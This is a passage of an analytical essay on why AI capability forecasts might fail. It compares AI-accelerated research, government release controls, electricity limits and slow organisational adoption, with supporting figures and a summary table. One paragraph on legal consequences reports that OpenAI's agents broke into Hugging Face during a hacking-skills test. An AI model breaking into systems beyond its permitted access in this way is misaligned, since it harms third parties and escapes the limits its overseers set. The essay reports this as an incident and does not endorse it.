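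Governments have begun to act. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims requiring licences. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, 2026).

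Accidents have also started to have legal consequences. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But none of this yet adds work to every new model, the way the nuclear rules added work to every reactor.

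The driver is harder to measure now than in the 1970s, when the nuclear regulator published its guides. The American framework is officially voluntary, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The only completed effect that can be clearly measured is Anthropic's withdrawal, which lasted 19 days.

The length of the delay matters a great deal here, because most of these measures apply to a model's release. If every model came out 30 days late, users would always be a month behind, or about a twelfth of a year's progress, but capability would grow as fast as before. Interest on a half-built reactor made delay ruinous, but a finished model waiting for approval ties up much less money.

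Rules about release also leave companies free to use new models internally, so they wouldn't slow AI's contribution to research. To cancel a doubling in the pace of progress, rules would have to restrict research or training enough to roughly halve their speed. An agreed pause would slow them by more than that, but it could be reversed as quickly as it began.

*Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published by Transformer, objects to the timing of Amodei's plan for regulating AI. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours starting with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and using the evidence they produce to write stricter ones. But he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, and governments rarely move that fast. The nuclear rules built up over most of a decade, and AI could change beyond recognition in that time.

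The export-control order took effect at once and needed no new law, and the Calvert Cliffs court judgment also worked quickly. A slow legislature is therefore weak evidence that rules will come too late, though it does suggest that rules made quickly will be improvised.

Comparing release dates inside and outside the European Union, or comparing countries with different rules, might serve the same purpose as the comparison between reactors and coal plants. But that would take several years of releases, and companies tend to build one model for the whole world.

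### Electricity and grid connections

Chips need power, so an electricity shortage would restrict computing, the other large component of a capability forecast. Of the four candidates, this one is most like the heat that stopped processors from getting faster, because physics and construction times set the limit.

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold growth back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and the agency doesn't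 expect all of them to be built.

The driver is easy to measure. Enlit World (2026), citing the same agency, reports that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so reaching 1,000 by 2030 means growth of about 16% a year. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that the computing used to train leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year. If training used a constant share of data-centre power, sustaining that growth would require chips to do almost four times as much computing per unit of electricity each year as the year before.

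The main weakness of the argument is that a single training run's share of the world's data-centre power is not constant. The share is small, so it can grow for some time. But if the computing used for training grows 4.5-fold a year, after five years it would be more than 1,800 times what it was at the start, while total power would have doubled. Better chips and a larger share for training would have to cover the gap of about 900-fold. Growth in computing will therefore probably slow at some point, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether that happens in 2027 or 2030.

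The forecasts may also be poor evidence of a power shortage, because planned projects may never be built, as happened with most of the gas import terminals proposed in the 2000s. Developers may also apply for grid connections in several places and build in only one. Better evidence would be the number of finished data centres standing idle for lack of power, or of training runs that AI developers have postponed for the same reason.

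Even a complete halt in the growth of computing might not reverse a forecast. Based on how Ho and colleagues divide progress between computing and algorithms, a halt would remove a little under half of the yearly growth in capability, and less if Anthropic's experience with smaller-than-expected training runs is typical. Algorithms that need less computing to reach a given level of capability also need less electricity.

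However, researchers also need computing for experiments. Kwa notes that computing is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 each year, and a power shortage would remove this gain too. Power therefore limits algorithmic progress more than it appears to when algorithms and computing are treated separately.

Anthropic's smaller training runs are the closest example of a similar technology without the mechanism. They suggest that a developer can progress for a while without the largest data centres. But Anthropic was also buying far more chips for research, so the runs don't suggest that a developer can progress without any growth in computing.

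### Slow change in organisations

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society slowly. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had great effects, but through the choices of many people and organisations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

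Their position has since moved closer to that of people who expect rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to continue improving quickly and take AI's automation of AI research seriously. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

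Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. A forecast that assumed diseases would be cured faster in the same proportion would leave out the slowest step. Kapoor and colleagues treat this bottleneck as a problem to work on, asking for example what prevents companies from testing drugs on computer models and how regulators might change.

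The mechanism therefore affects how people use AI, so a forecast of capability could come true without any of the expected effects. It already has some support, since the best-known AI forecasts that proved too high were mostly about people handing their work over to AI.

Slow organisational change differs from the other candidates because it already shaped the past cases. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so a forecast of AI's spread based on that history already allows for the delay. Slow reorganisation could overturn only a forecast that goes straight from AI's capabilities to its economic effects. Forecasters who rely on the history of adoption run the opposite risk, that AI will spread faster than electricity did.

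Some evidence suggests that AI adoption is accelerating. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that increase comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

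Revenue is also only a rough measure of the driver, which is how quickly organisations change the way they work, because a company can pay for AI without changing its procedures. Better measures might be how long a hospital takes to change a treatment protocol, or a regulator to approve a drug, before and after AI becomes available. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure some of AI's benefits and harms through a new non-profit organisation, so the data may improve.

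AI companies are the closest thing to a case without the mechanism, because they write the software, know how to use it and need nobody's permission to reorganise. If AI transforms their work while hospitals and law firms change little, that would support the view that the pace depends on how quickly organisations change. It would also mean that slow organisations offer little protection against the first candidate, because the research that matters happens inside a few companies that change quickly.

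### The four candidates compared

| Question | AI speeding up AI research | Safety rules and public reaction | Electricity | Slow organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Algorithmic efficiency | Release dates, or research itself under a pause | Computing for training and experiments | Use of AI |
| Driver | Uplift to researchers, rising fast on surveys and counts of code | Binding requirements, growing but partly secret | Power supplied, growing about 16% a year | Time to change working practices, rarely measured |
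| Completed results | About 1.9 times faster at one company, with most evidence redacted | One 19-day withdrawal | Few so far | Past forecasts of use missed on the high side |
| Similar case without it | None clean | None yet | Smaller training runs, in part | AI companies themselves |
| Size needed to reverse a forecast | Growth in uplift that outpaces rising difficulty | Research slowed by about half | Growth in computing stopped for years | Years of delay between capability and use |

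AI's effect on research has the strongest evidence of a large and growing driver, and it would change a capability forecast the most. There is still no measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and no comparison that separates AI's effect from that of the extra computing Anthropic had at the same time. Safety rules have the clearest historical parallel but the fewest completed results, so any estimate of their eventual effect is a guess about politics. The driver for electricity is well measured, but it is unclear when electricity will become a constraint. For organisations, nobody has yet measured the driver well enough to say whether it is speeding up.

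Two of these mechanisms could act at once in opposite directions. Suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research without diminishing returns, so that algorithmic efficiency improves 36-fold in a year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, algorithms would then add 0.60 to capability instead of 0.30. If a power shortage stopped the growth in computing in the same year, computing would add nothing instead of its usual 0.25. Capability would rise by 0.60, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary year.

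A forecaster who had simply extended the trend would be almost exactly right and might conclude that nothing unusual had happened. The EIA's projections of energy consumption also contained errors that hid each other. When the chip shortage ended, the forecast would suddenly fail, because the acceleration that the shortage had hidden would still be there. In practice the two effects would not cancel so exactly, because scarce chips would also slow the research.

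One mechanism can also trigger another. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have backed a statement warning that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need the option to buy time. If METR's estimate holds up, the acceleration could lead to a pause. A forecaster who gave each mechanism a separate probability and weighted the forecasts accordingly would miss this link, because strict rules are more likely if AI research is speeding up.
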